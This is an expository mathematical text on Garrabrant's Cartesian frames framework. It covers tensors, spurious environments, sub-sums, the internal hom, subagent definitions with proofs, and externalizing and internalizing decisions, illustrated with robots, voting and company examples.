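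The tensor makes sense only for agents that do not overlap. Suppose the agent of C has an option a that ensures a set S, and the agent of D has an option b that prevents it. For any morphism (g, h), a · h(b) and b ⋆ g(a) must be the same world, but the first would be in S and the second outside it. So no morphism exists, and the tensor has rows but no columns. In particular, an agent that controls anything cannot form a team with itself, because one copy could ensure a set while the other prevented it.

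When agents can form a team, the order and grouping of its members don't matter, and replacing a frame with an equivalent one gives an equivalent tensor. The tensor also distributes over the sum, so (C₀ ⊕ C₁) ⊗ D is the same as (C₀ ⊗ D) ⊕ (C₁ ⊗ D), up to relabelling. For example, a supervisor who always has the drilling robot and can choose between two mining robots is in the same position as one who chooses between the two resulting teams.

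Garrabrant and colleagues hope combining agents in this way will help philosophers compare individual and group rationality. In social choice theory, which includes Arrow's theorem on turning individual rankings into a group ranking, the members and the group all rank the same alternatives. A team of agents, however, can have options that none of its members has, and we can judge it by the same standard as its members, such as whether it maximises expected utility. Garrabrant and colleagues leave such judgements for later work because a frame assigns no probabilities to its environment states.

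### Spurious environments

The formulas for the sum and the tensor use only the two tables and include every column consistent with them. Some of these columns may be impossible in the situation we are modelling. Suppose the robots' frames had columns for hard and soft ground instead of the other robot's behaviour. Their sum would include a column in which the ground is hard if the supervisor takes the mining robot and soft if it takes the drilling robot. This is impossible because the supervisor's choice does not affect the ground. Garrabrant calls such columns spurious environments.

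He shows the same effect in a prisoner's dilemma between Alice and Bob, with Alice's payoffs as the worlds. If Alice cooperates, she gets 2 or 0, depending on whether Bob cooperates or defects. If she defects, she gets 3 or 1. We might expect to recover her whole frame by adding the frame in which she can only cooperate to the frame in which she can only defect. The sum has four columns instead of two:

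| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob copies Alice | Bob does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Alice defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The last two columns are spurious if Bob moves without seeing what Alice does. They would be correct in a game where he sees her move before choosing his own. The two one-row frames are the same in both games.

The tensor can go wrong in the same way. Suppose Alice and Bob can each press a button, and a world records only whether anyone presses it (P) or nobody does (N). Alice's frame is:

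| | someone else presses | nobody else presses |
|---|---|---|
| **press** | P | P |
| **don't press** | P | N |

Bob's frame is identical. To find the tensor, fill in a grid of their joint options. Every entry in the row "press" is P in both frames, so the grid must contain P wherever at least one of them presses. The remaining cell, where neither presses, can be N or P, and both choices leave only columns that already appear in the two frames. The tensor therefore has two columns:

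| | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **both press** | P | P |
| **only Alice presses** | P | P |
| **only Bob presses** | P | P |
| **neither presses** | N | P |

In column φ₂, the button is pressed, but not by Alice or Bob. If only they can reach the button, φ₂ is spurious. If a third person, Charlie, can also reach it, φ₂ describes what happens when Charlie presses it. Neither Alice's frame nor Bob's changes between these cases, because each includes only the possibility that "someone else presses", without distinguishing who. We therefore cannot recover the team's frame from its members' frames.

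The ambiguity disappears if the worlds are detailed enough to list who pressed the button. If only Alice and Bob can press it, their tables have the same form as the two robots' tables, and the tensor has one column. If Charlie can press it too, the tables have the same form as the three voters' tables, and the tensor has two columns.

The tensor of two frames can depend on whether we coarsen before or after combining them. We can turn the robots' tables into the button tables by keeping only whether any robot is working, which merges md, mw and wd into one world. The tensor of the detailed frames has one column, and it still has one after we coarsen it. If we coarsen the two frames first, their tensor has two columns. Sums and products give the same frame in either order.

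The gap can be wider. Suppose a party takes place if at least two of Jack, Kate and Luke vote for it, and we keep only whether it takes place. After we delete duplicates, Jack's frame and Kate's frame each have two rows and three columns: the party happens regardless, it fails regardless, or it depends on this voter. The real team of Jack and Kate has two columns, one for each of Luke's votes, but the tensor of the coarse frames has six. They are the six ways in which the party could depend on the two votes without a vote in favour ever counting against it:

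| | never | both needed | Kate decides | Jack decides | either is enough | always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **both in favour** | N | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| **only Jack in favour** | N | N | N | Y | Y | Y |
| **only Kate in favour** | N | N | Y | N | Y | Y |
| **both against** | N | N | N | N | N | Y |

Luke's two possible votes produce "both needed" and "either is enough". *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* describes another voting system, in which all six columns are real. After the vote, someone flips a coin. On heads the majority wins, and on tails a randomly chosen voter decides alone. Jack's and Kate's coarse frames are each the same under both systems, so we cannot tell from these frames which system is in use.

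### Sub-sums and sub-tensors

Garrabrant's solution is to allow some columns to be deleted. A **sub-sum** of C and D keeps all the rows of C ⊕ D and some set X of its columns, such that the rows from A alone form a frame equivalent to C and the rows from B alone form a frame equivalent to D.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the top row must therefore still contain both 2 and 0, and the bottom row both 3 and 1. Of the 16 possible sets of columns, seven meet this condition. One is the ordinary game, in which Bob cooperates or defects. Another keeps only the last two columns, so that Bob always responds to Alice's move, by copying it or by doing the opposite.

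A **sub-tensor** similarly keeps all the rows of C ⊗ D and a set X of its columns. X must be large enough that we can recover each frame by treating the other frame's options as part of the environment. That is, the frame with options A and environment states B × X must be equivalent to C, and the frame with options B and environment states A × X must be equivalent to D.

For Alice and Bob's button, the set {φ₁} passes the test because when Bob goes back into the environment, his two options supply both columns of Alice's original frame. The full set {φ₁, φ₂} also passes, with some duplicate columns. The set {φ₂} fails because the world N no longer appears, and the empty set fails too. So there are exactly two sub-tensors, one for a situation in which Alice and Bob are alone and one for a situation in which someone else could press the button.

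The conditions preserve every environment state that a member could face according to its own frame, up to duplicates. Deletion can remove particular combinations, but it cannot make a member's environment safer. Because these states are preserved, the combined agent also still contains the original agents. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* uses sub-sums and sub-tensors to define parts that have fewer options than the whole and parts that have less refined options.

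The conditions do not determine the correct frame. For the party vote with six columns, they allow 40 of the 64 possible sets of columns, including the pair that describes simple majority rule, the full set of six, and a pair in which either Jack alone or Kate alone decides. Garrabrant therefore defines C ⊞ D and C ⊠ D as the sets of all sub-sums and all sub-tensors. The modeller has to choose a member of the set using knowledge about the situation that the two frames leave out.

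The full sum of two frames is always a sub-sum if neither environment is empty, but the full tensor may not be a sub-tensor. For example, if a robot has any control, the tensor of its frame with itself has no columns, so no set of columns can reproduce the robot's original frame, and no sub-tensor exists.

### Par and the internal hom

The dual of the tensor is called par and written ⅋. An option of C ⅋ D is a morphism (g, h) from C* to D, and an environment state is a pair (e, f), with e in E and f in F. The option and state together give the world g(e) ⋆ f, which equals h(f) · e by the adjointness condition.

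Equivalently, C ⅋ D = (C* ⊗ D*)*. We swap agent and environment in both frames, form a team from the two original environments, and swap back. For the two robots, par gives a single row containing all four worlds, which is the frame of an agent with no influence. If the worlds also record whether the ground is hard or soft, par gives no rows, because one environment could make the ground hard while the other made it soft. Par is trivial in this way whenever something outside both agents determines a fact about the world. Garrabrant finds par much harder to interpret than the tensor, doesn't expect to use it often, and includes it for completeness.

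The internal hom, written ⊸ and pronounced "lollipop", is more useful. It turns the set of morphisms between two frames into the agent of a new frame:

C ⊸ D = (hom(C, D), A × F, ⋄), where (g, h) ⋄ (a, f) = g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f).

Garrabrant describes C ⊸ D as D with a C-shaped hole in it. If D is a football team and C is one of its players, then C ⊸ D is the team with a gap where that player was. Its options are the possible ways of fitting the player into the gap. Its environment must supply both the missing player (an element of A) and the surroundings of the whole team (an element of F).

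The robots show how this works in a table. Let T be the frame of the supervisor who controls both robots, with its single column φ, and consider C ⊸ T, the team without the mining robot. A morphism (g, h) from C to T sends φ to one of the mining robot's environment states, d or w. Since every world appears in exactly one row of T, the choice of h(φ) also determines g. There are therefore two morphisms:

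| C ⊸ T | m, φ | w, φ |
|---|---|---|
| **h(φ) = d** | md | wd |
| **h(φ) = w** | mw | ww |

Removing the mining robot from the two-robot team leaves the drilling robot's frame D, in which the mining robot is the environment.

The frame T has the same form as the all-powerful agent's table, which has every world in a single column. Garrabrant calls that frame ⊥ and proves that C ⊸ ⊥ is always the dual of C. So we could define an agent's environment as what remains when we remove the agent from an agent that decides everything. The internal hom can also be written using the tensor and the dual, because C ⊸ D is the same as (C ⊗ D*)*.

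A commenter under *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* suggested using C ⊸ D to model an organisational role that any suitable person could fill. But the operation describes a gap in one particular frame rather than a role in general, and the commenter's attempts to compose roles led to contradictions.

### Combination and succession

None of these operations represents one decision followed by another, although some can be read as a sequence of events. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* suggests that in a sum, the agent first chooses which game to play, then moves in it simultaneously with the environment. In a product, the environment chooses the game, the agent sees the choice, and then both move. Garrabrant offers these readings as optional. Even if we accept them, the agent plays only one of the two games, so the supervisor never operates the mining robot and then the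 drilling robot.

In the tensor, the supervisor operates both robots, but the table doesn't specify the order. Suppose the supervisor sets the mining robot to m or w at noon and the drilling robot to d or w an hour later, remembering its first choice. A policy then consists of one choice at noon and a reply to each of the two possible first choices, so there are 2 × 2² = 8 policies. Each policy uses only one of its two replies, because its choice at noon rules out the other. After we merge the duplicate rows, four remain, with the worlds md, mw, wd and ww. This is the same as the tensor, in which the supervisor sets both robots at once.

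The sequences of decisions we built earlier also differ from all five operations. In those, the first frame's entries were snapshots, and the resulting snapshot determined which table came next. The sum, product, tensor, par and internal hom each take two frames over the same W and return a frame over W. Unlike sequential composition in some other theories, such as open games, they do not pass the result of one frame to another.

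Composing morphisms can look like succession, because we apply one map and then another. If (g₀, h₀) is a morphism from C to D and (g₁, h₁) is a morphism from D to a third frame K, their composite is

(g₁, h₁) ∘ (g₀, h₀) = (g₁ ∘ g₀, h₀ ∘ h₁).

The composite sends each option of C to an option of K, by way of D, and sends each environment state of K back to one of C. For instance, one morphism from the mining robot's frame C to the sum C ⊕ D sends m to the option "mining robot: m" and sends each column of the sum to its first part. Another morphism, from C ⊕ D to the two-robot team T, sends the column φ to "d, w". It must send "mining robot: m" to the team's option (m, d), because both give the world md. The composite therefore sends m to (m, d) and φ to d. All three tables describe the mining robot's single choice to mine, and the world is md in each.

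We can express composition within the theory, since for any frames C, D and K there is a morphism from (C ⊸ D) ⊗ (D ⊸ K) to C ⊸ K. In the tensor, each of the agent's options is a pair of translations, one from C to D and one from D to K, and the morphism sends the pair to its composite.

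## A frame inside another agent's choices

The sum, the tensor and the internal hom all join frames over the same set of worlds. Another construction joins frames over different sets of worlds by using one frame's options as the other's worlds. Garrabrant introduced it in *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, an earlier post in the sequence. This construction gives the most intuitive definition of a subagent.

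Let D = (V, E, ·) be a frame over W, so V is the set of D's options. Let Z = (B, F, ⋆) be a frame over V, which means that every cell of Z contains an option of D. Together they give a frame over W:

D°(Z) = (B, F × E, ⋄), where b ⋄ (f, e) = (b ⋆ f) · e.

To evaluate it, look up the entry b ⋆ f in Z. That entry is a row of D, so we can combine it with an environment state e of D and get a world. A single evaluation function can't repeat in this way, but here there are two functions, and the output of the first is by definition a row of the second table. (The worlds of Z are single options of D. Using whole frames as worlds would be a different step.)

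### Alice's place in the team

Take Alice and Bob's button again, with the worlds P (someone presses it) and N (nobody does). Rohin Shah gives the two-person team a frame with full control over the button. It has two options and a single environment state e, in which nothing else happens:

| D (the team) | e |
|---|---|
| **press** | P |
| **leave alone** | N |

Alice helps to decide which of these two options the team takes. Her position within the team is a frame Z whose entries are the team's options:

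| Z (Alice within the team) | Bob presses | Bob doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice presses** | press | press |
| **Alice doesn't** | press | leave alone |

To find the bottom right cell of D°(Z), note that if neither of them presses, the team's option is "leave alone", and (leave alone) · e = N. The other three cells work in the same way:

| D°(Z) | Bob presses, e | Bob doesn't, e |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice presses** | P | P |
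| **Alice doesn't** | P | N |

This is Alice's own frame from the tensor discussion. If Charlie could also reach the button, D would have a second column with P in both rows, but D°(Z) would still reduce to the same table after we delete duplicates.

Besides representing a team, D can supply detail that Z leaves out. Suppose the worlds of Z record only whether Amy has a sandwich or spaghetti for lunch, and we want worlds that also record the colour of her socks. Each lunch can go with different sock colours, so no single function from the old worlds to the new ones can add this detail. Instead, we can let D have the two lunches as its options and "red socks" and "yellow socks" as its environment states. D°(Z) then describes Amy's lunch decision in finer detail, with the socks left to the environment. Coarsening, which removes detail, needs only one function.

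### Repeating the step

Alice's options can be the worlds of a third frame. Rohin Shah points out that a single mind, like a team, can often be seen as several interacting parts. For a simpler case, suppose the button has a spring-loaded cover for Alice only, which she must lift with her left hand while she pushes with her right. Let Y = (H, L, •) be the frame of her right hand, where H contains the options "push" and "stay", and L contains the environment states "cover lifted" and "cover closed". The entry is "Alice presses" if the hand pushes and the cover is lifted, and "Alice doesn't" otherwise.

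The nested frame over P and N is:

| | lifted, Bob presses | lifted, Bob doesn't | closed, Bob presses | closed, Bob doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **push** | P | P | P | N |
| **stay** | P | N | P | N |

The team controls whether someone presses the button. Alice can ensure that it happens but can't prevent it, and her right hand can do neither.

We can build this table in two ways. One is to place the hand within the team first, which gives the frame Z°(Y) over the team's options, and then apply D° to the result. The other is to find Alice's frame D°(Z) first and then place the hand within it. For a hand option y, a cover state l, a choice f by Bob and an environment state e, both give the world

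((y • l) ⋆ f) · e.

The first method labels the columns ((l, f), e), and the second labels them (l, (f, e)). Moving the brackets matches the columns one to one, so D°(Z°(Y)) and (D°(Z))°(Y) are isomorphic.

The step can be repeated to any finite depth. With n frames, each over the options of the next one out, the innermost agent picks one option, each frame contributes one environment state, and the evaluation functions apply from the inside outwards. The result has one row for each row of the innermost frame. Its number of columns is the product of the column counts of all n frames, although many columns may be duplicates.

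### Nesting does not order events in time

The brackets in ((y • l) ⋆ f) · e give the order of calculation, which need not be the order of events. If Bob pressed the button yesterday and Alice lifts the cover today, the calculation uses today's event before yesterday's, because the cover belongs to the innermost layer and Bob to the next one out. The table would be the same if Bob pressed the button tomorrow.

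Nesting also gives the agent only one choice. In the frames we built for successive decisions, an option was a pair (a, α) of a first act and a plan for the second, whereas an option of D°(Z) is just b. The entry b ⋆ f is an option of D, but the agent of Z doesn't choose again once it is fixed, and the environment supplies everything else.

The construction therefore describes which agent's choice helps to determine the other's. If the decisions happen in sequence, policies still have to represent that sequence. The options in V can be policies, in which case Z describes how one participant helps to determine the whole agent's policy.

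### Three definitions of a subagent

Garrabrant calls a football player a subagent of the team, and an agent who has made a commitment a subagent of her earlier self. The committed agent is not part of her earlier self in the way the player is part of the team, but Garrabrant argues that both are cases of one concept. Garrabrant and colleagues use the same relation for the departments of a company and for one agent before and after a commitment.

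Let C = (A, X, •) and D = (V, E, ·) be frames over W. The notation C ◁ D means that C's agent is a subagent of D's agent, or "C is a subagent of D" for short. There are three ways to define it:

- The currying definition requires a frame Z over V such that C ≃ D°(Z).
- The covering definition requires that, for every environment state x of C, there are a morphism (g, h) from C to D and an environment state e of D with h(e) = x.
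- The categorical definition requires that every morphism from C to ⊥ is the composite of a morphism from C to D and a morphism from D to ⊥. (The frame ⊥ has every world in W in a single column.)

The first definition is the easiest to interpret. C's agent plays a game Z whose outcome is what D's agent does. "Currying" means rewriting a function of several arguments as a function that returns another function. Each option v of D acts as a function that takes an environment state e to the world v · e, so Z takes b and f and returns a function of e.

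The covering definition is usually the easiest to check. For Alice and the team, one morphism sends the team's state e back to "Bob presses" and sends both of Alice's options to "press". A second morphism sends e back to "Bob doesn't", and sends "Alice presses" to "press" and "Alice doesn't" to "leave alone". Together they cover both of Alice's columns.

Garrabrant and colleagues add that the covering definition is equivalent to having one morphism whose map h reaches all of X. Alice's frame shows that this claim is too strong. The team has one environment state and Alice has two, so no single map from the team's states can reach both of hers, but the definition allows a different morphism for each state.

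The covering and categorical definitions agree because the morphisms from C to ⊥ correspond one-to-one to the columns of C. Let j be the single environment state of ⊥. A morphism from C to ⊥ sends j to some x in X and, by the adjointness condition, sends each option a to the world a • x. Similarly, each morphism from D to ⊥ corresponds to a column e of D. Applying a morphism (g, h) from C to D and then the morphism for e sends j back to h(e), so the composite is the morphism for x exactly when h(e) = x.

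To get from the covering definition to the currying one, we can construct Z explicitly. Its options are those of C, its environment states are all the morphisms from C to D, and the entry for a and (g, h) is g(a). In D°(Z), the entry for a and ((g, h), e) is

g(a) · e = a • h(e),

so this column of D°(Z) is a copy of the column h(e) of C. By the covering definition every column of C has at least one copy, and D°(Z) is C with some columns repeated. The environment states of this Z are also the options of C ⊸ D, the team with a gap where the player was. In other words, the rest of the team is what the player faces inside the team.

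For the opposite direction, we first take C to be D°(Z) itself. Each environment state f of Z gives a morphism from D°(Z) to D that sends b to b ⋆ f and sends e back to (f, e). Together, these morphisms reach every column of D°(Z). If C is only equivalent to D°(Z), they translate into morphisms from C to D that reach each column or a duplicate of it. A duplicate has the same entries, so we can change one value of h from the duplicate to the column we want and still have a morphism.

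### Subagents of subagents

**Theorem.** If C ◁ D and D ◁ K, then C ◁ K.

*Proof.* Take any environment state x of C. Since C ◁ D, there are a morphism (g₀, h₀) from C to D and an environment state e of D with h₀(e) = x. Since D ◁ K, there are a morphism (g₁, h₁) from D to K and an environment state k of K with h₁(k) = e. The composite of the two morphisms goes from C to K and sends k back to h₀(h₁(k)) = x. So the morphisms from C to K cover every column of C. □

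If a personal assistant is a subagent of the sales department, and the sales department is a subagent of the company, then the assistant is a subagent of the company, but nothing follows about the finance department. Garrabrant and colleagues use this example to show that the subagent relation can hold between some parts of an organisation but not others.

Every frame is a subagent of itself, but two frames can be subagents of each other without being equivalent. Garrabrant's example is a pair, Alice and Bob, who will have either cake or pie. Alice leads, and she can choose the cake, choose the pie or leave the choice to Bob:

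| | Bob would pick cake | Bob would pick pie |
|---|---|---|
| **cake** | cake | cake |
| **pie** | pie | pie |
| **let Bob choose** | cake | pie |

Together, the two have a frame with one column, containing cake and pie. Alice is in this pair, so her frame is a subagent of the pair's frame. If Alice commits to making the choice herself, she loses the third row and her two columns become duplicates, leaving the pair's frame. So the pair is also a subagent of Alice, although her original table has three distinct rows and theirs has two.

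### Additive and multiplicative subagents

The frame Z in the currying definition can differ from D in two ways. It may leave out some of D's options, and it may let other people influence which option D's agent takes. An additive subagent involves only the first difference, and a multiplicative subagent only the second.

C is an additive subagent of D, written C ◁₊ D, if we can get C, up to equivalence, by deleting rows from D. Consider the driver from earlier once she has found the country road. Each entry is how much she likes the outcome:

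| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside road** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **country road** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If she rules out the country road, she still faces the same weather, and the first two rows form the frame of an additive subagent. In the currying definition, Z has the options "seaside road" and "highway" and a single column containing those same two roads. Because Z has only one column, she alone decides which road she takes. An equivalent definition of C ◁₊ D therefore requires some Z with exactly one environment state such that C ≃ D°(Z).

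C is a multiplicative subagent of D, written C ◁× D, if there are sets I, J and K and a function m from I × J × K to W such that, up to equivalence,

- D has options I × J, environment states K and entries m(i, j, k);
- C has options I, environment states J × K and the same entries m(i, j, k).

In D, one agent chooses both i and j. In C, the agent chooses only i, and the environment determines j. Moving a choice from the agent to the environment in this way is called externalizing.

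Garrabrant and colleagues mention a company's sales and finance departments without giving tables. Suppose sales sets a high or low price, finance sets a large or small advertising budget, and demand is strong or weak. If the worlds are profits, the company's frame might be:

| Company | strong demand | weak demand |
|---|---|---|
| **high price, large budget** | 9 | 1 |
| **high price, small budget** | 6 | 3 |
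| **low price, large budget** | 7 | 4 |
| **low price, small budget** | 5 | 2 |

The sales department has the same eight entries in a different arrangement:

| Sales | large, strong | large, weak | small, strong | small, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **high price** | 9 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| **low price** | 7 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The company can guarantee a profit of at least 4 by combining a low price with a large budget. The sales department alone can guarantee only 2, since finance may choose a small budget. Sales is also not a subagent of finance. In the column "large, strong", the profit is 9 or 7 depending on the price. To cover this column, a morphism to the finance department's frame would need a column there that contains both numbers. But each of finance's columns fixes a price and a level of demand, and none contains both.

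The driver is not a multiplicative subagent of her earlier self, because a multiplicative subagent's table contains all of D's worlds and hers is missing the 6. The sales department is not an additive subagent of the company, because its table has four distinct columns and deleting rows from the company's two-column table can't produce four.

A subagent C of D is multiplicative exactly when some Z with C ≃ D°(Z) contains every option of D among its entries. Replacing each option v of D with one row (b, f) for each cell of Z that contains v gives every option at least one row, and any extra rows are duplicates. So D is equivalent to a frame with options B × F and environment states E, while D°(Z) has options B and environment states F × E. This matches the definition with I = B, J = F and K = E. The converse uses the frame whose entry for i and j is the pair (i, j), with extra columns if D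 has duplicate options that no pair would otherwise reach.

*Cartesian Frames Definitions*, which lists the main definitions in the sequence, states both relations in further ways. C is an additive subagent of D if a single morphism from C to D covers all of C's columns, counting duplicate columns as one. This is nearly the condition that was too strong for subagents in general. C is a multiplicative subagent of D exactly when C ◁ D and D* ◁ C*. For the company, the second condition means that demand is a subagent of demand and the finance department combined, which is everything the sales department faces.

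The sub-sums and sub-tensors of the last section give examples of these two relations. *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors* proves that both frames that go into a sub-sum or a sub-tensor are subagents of the result. For a sub-sum, the proof uses a Z whose single column lists the options of one part. For a sub-tensor, it uses a Z in which the two members choose the two halves of a joint option, so every joint option appears. The parts of a sub-sum are therefore additive subagents, and the members of a sub-tensor are multiplicative subagents.

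### The decomposition theorem

Many subagents are neither additive nor multiplicative. Suppose the company can also close down, which gives a profit of 0 whatever the demand, and no combination of choices by the two departments amounts to closing down. The sales department's table doesn't change, so it lacks a world that the company's table now has. Sales is therefore not a multiplicative subagent, and it still has too many columns to be an additive one. It is still a subagent, because it is a multiplicative subagent of the company that has ruled out closing down, which is in turn an additive subagent of the full company.

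**Theorem.** C ◁ D if and only if there is a frame D′ such that C ◁× D′ and D′ ◁₊ D.

*Proof.* Suppose C ◁ D. By the currying definition, there is a frame Z over D's options with C ≃ D°(Z). Let V′ be the set of options of D that appear in Z, and let D′ be D with only the rows in V′. Since D′ comes from D by deleting rows, D′ ◁₊ D.

Every entry of Z is in V′, so Z is also a frame over the options of D′, and every option of D′ appears in Z. D and D′ have the same environment and agree on the rows in V′, so D′°(Z) = D°(Z) ≃ C. Hence C ◁× D′.

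Conversely, additive and multiplicative subagents are both subagents, so C ◁ D′ and D′ ◁ D. By transitivity, C ◁ D. □

In a comment under *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant described the subagent relation as the transitive closure of the additive and multiplicative subagent relations. This means that a finite chain of additive and multiplicative steps leads from any subagent to its superagent. By the theorem, two steps are always enough.

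We can usually also take the steps in the other order. If Z has at least one column, we can add a row to it for each option v of D, with v in every cell. The enlarged frame Z′ contains every option of D, so D°(Z′) is a multiplicative subagent of D. Deleting the new rows gives D°(Z) again, so C is an additive subagent of D°(Z′). In the example, D°(Z′) is a sales department that can overrule finance and dictate the whole plan, or even close the company. If it commits never to use those powers, it becomes the actual department.

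### Committing and assuming

Committing deletes rows, and assuming deletes columns. For a frame C = (A, E, ·) and subsets B of A and F of E,

- Commit^B(C) is the frame (B, E, ·), in which the agent has committed to an option in B;
- Assume^F(C) is the frame (A, F, ·), which describes the agent on the assumption that the environment state is in F.

In both, · keeps its old values on the rows and columns that remain. A commitment may leave much undecided. In Rohin Shah's example, Alice commits to eating out but doesn't say at which restaurant.

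The ultimatum game from earlier illustrates both operations. If the responder commits to rejecting an offer of 3, two of the four policies remain:

| Responder | Offer 6 | Offer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept 6, reject 3** | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **Reject 6, reject 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The column "Offer 3" is still there. A responder might make this commitment hoping for a better offer, but a frame contains no prediction of what the proposer will do.

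If the proposer assumes that the responder will reject 3, the proposer's frame loses the columns in which the responder accepts 3:

| Proposer | Accept 6, reject 3 | Reject 6, reject 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Offer 6** | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **Offer 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

This is the transpose of the responder's table. In general, assuming F in a frame is the same as taking the dual, committing to F, and taking the dual again.

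Commit^B(C) is always an additive subagent of C. Assuming removes columns, so it usually produces a stronger agent, but this doesn't make C a subagent of Assume^F(C). For example, if we assume rain for the agent who chooses whether to carry an umbrella without seeing the weather, the new table has one column, with the worlds ur and nr. The original agent's column for sun contains us and ns, which don't appear in the new table, so no morphism can cover that column. A subagent's environment must be one it could face inside the larger agent, and an agent who assumes rain can't produce sunshine.

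Committing, unlike assuming, can leave the agent unable to control or observe sets that it could before. Suppose an agent who sees the weather commits to the two unconditional options, u and n. Rain is then no longer observable, because the agent has given up the rows that depended on the weather. If the agent commits to u alone, every set becomes observable, as for any agent with a single row.

We can also specify a commitment by a set S of worlds. Commit^S(C) keeps the rows that lie wholly inside S, while Commit^∖S(C) keeps all the others. For the agent who sees the weather, let S be the set of worlds where the agent carries an umbrella. Commit^S leaves only the row u. Commit^∖S leaves n, u↔r and u↔s, because in each of these rows the agent goes without an umbrella in some weather. This is weaker than a commitment never to carry one, which would leave only n. Assume^S(C) keeps the columns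 that lie wholly inside S, and Assume^∖S(C) keeps the rest. For example, Assume^∖S with S = {m} deletes the meteor's column from the third umbrella table.

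## Moving earlier decisions into the environment

Committing can represent an agent after its first decision, but only if we know what it decided. After White commits to one opening, the table keeps only the rows with that opening. Externalizing produces a frame that still contains every opening but gives the agent only the later decisions. We need such a frame to say that White sees Black's reply whatever the opening was.

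### Externalizing

Take the company from the last section, which sets a price and an advertising budget. Suppose we move the budget into the environment and let the agent keep the price. The sales department's frame was one way to do this, with the two rows "high price" and "low price". But a company that settled its budget last month knows what the budget is when it sets the price, so it can charge a high price with one budget and a low price with the other. Its frame has four rows:

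| Company after the budget | large, strong | large, weak | small, strong | small, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **high price either way** | 9 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| **high if large, low if small** | 9 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| **low if large, high if small** | 7 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| **low price either way** | 7 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

This agent can guarantee a profit of at least 3 by choosing the plan in the third row. The sales department could guarantee only 2, and the company that also chooses its budget could guarantee 4.

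For the general definition, let C = (A, E, ·) be a frame and let B be a partition of A, which divides the options into nonempty parts that don't overlap. A choice function q for B picks one option q(b) from each part b. Garrabrant writes A/B for the set of all such functions (elsewhere in mathematics the same notation usually means the set of parts). Externalizing B gives

External^B(C) = (A/B, B × E, ⋆), where q ⋆ (b, e) = q(b) · e.

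Each new environment state consists of a part b and an old environment state e. The agent's choice function selects an option from b, and the old evaluation function maps that option and e to a world. In the example, one part contains the large-budget options and the other contains the small-budget options. Each of the four rows is a choice of one option from each part.

We can also build this frame from operations we already have. If the company commits to a large budget, the rows (9, 1) and (7, 4) remain. If it commits to a small budget, the rows (6, 3) and (5, 2) remain. The product of these two frames is the table above, because in a product the environment chooses which frame the agent gets and the agent has a plan for each. In the original frame, the company made that choice, as the agent of a sub-sum does. Externalizing therefore moves the choice from the agent to the environment.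 It also changes the agent's number of options from the sum of the sizes of the parts to their product. Here 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4, but the sum and product usually differ.

The decision that went to the environment belongs to an agent of its own, whose frame Garrabrant writes with a slash:

External^/B(C) = (B, A/B × E, ⋄), where b ⋄ (q, e) = q(b) · e.

In the example, this agent sets the budget, and its environment consists of the pricing plan and demand. Together the two agents make up the whole company, in the sense that C is equivalent to a sub-tensor of their frames.

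Each of them is therefore a multiplicative subagent of C, one that makes part of a joint choice. To check this from the definition, let m(q, b, e) = q(b) · e. An agent who chooses both q and b can take any option a of C, because some choice function picks a from the part b that contains it. This agent's frame is therefore equivalent to C, and each of the two subagents makes one of its two choices.

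### From parts of the world to parts of the agent

We can use a partition of W to specify what to externalize in every frame over W, whereas a partition of one frame's options applies only to that frame. Let T be a partition of W. For a frame C over W, let B be the partition of C's options that puts a and a′ in the same part exactly when, for every environment state e, the worlds a · e and a′ · e lie in the same part of T. Then External^T(C) is External^B(C).

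The company's eight profits are all different, so we can tell the budget from the profit. The profits 9, 1, 7 and 4 come from a large budget, and 6, 3, 5 and 2 come from a small one. If these two sets of profits are the parts of T, the rule groups the company's options by budget, and External^T(C) is the table above.

Suppose instead that T separates the profits under strong demand (9, 6, 7 and 5) from those under weak demand (1, 3, 4 and 2). No option affects the demand, so all four options belong to one part, and a choice function picks just one of them. Externalizing therefore leaves the frame unchanged, since it takes away only what the agent could influence.

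The parts of B need not match the parts of T. Take the umbrella agent who sees the weather, and let T separate the worlds with an umbrella from those without one. T has two parts, but B has four, because the agent's four policies all differ in when they lead to an umbrella (always, never, only in rain, and only in sun). Each part contains one policy, so there is only one choice function and the agent has one row left. Moving "whether I carry an umbrella" into the environment has moved the entire policy there.

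Starting from a partition of worlds has two further advantages. Equivalent frames give equivalent results, so duplicates don't matter. Externalizing the same T twice also has the same effect as doing it once, because no option affects T after the first time.

### Internalizing

The dual operation moves a decision the other way. Let F be a partition of the environment states. Internalizing F gives

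Internal^F(C) = (F × A, E/F, ⋆), where (f, a) ⋆ q = a · q(f).

Internalizing a partition F of the environment states lets the agent pick a part f of F in addition to its own option a, while the environment chooses a function q that selects one state from each part. This is the same as taking the dual, externalizing F and taking the dual again. As with options, a partition T of worlds determines F by putting two environment states in the same part if, under each option, they lead to worlds in the same part of T. Since externalizing gives a product of frames with commitments, internalizing gives a sum of frames with assumptions.

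The agent who chooses an umbrella without seeing the weather shows the effect of internalizing and then externalizing. Let T separate rain from sun. Internalizing T lets the agent choose the weather as well as the umbrella, so its frame has the four worlds ur, us, nr and ns in a single column. Externalizing T then gives the choice of weather to the environment and splits the agent's four options into two parts, one for rain and one for sun. Each of the four resulting choice functions gives an umbrella decision for each kind of weather, so the result is the frame of the agent who sees the weather.

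Garrabrant uses this to define observation. A partition is observable if all of its parts are observable sets. For an agent with at least one option and a finite partition T, T is observable in C exactly when internalizing T and then externalizing it gives a frame equivalent to C. An agent that can already observe T gains nothing from these two steps, but the blind umbrella agent gains two rows. Equivalently, T is observable when C is equivalent to the product of the frames Assume^S(C) for each part S of T, as in the earlier product of the frames for rain and sun.

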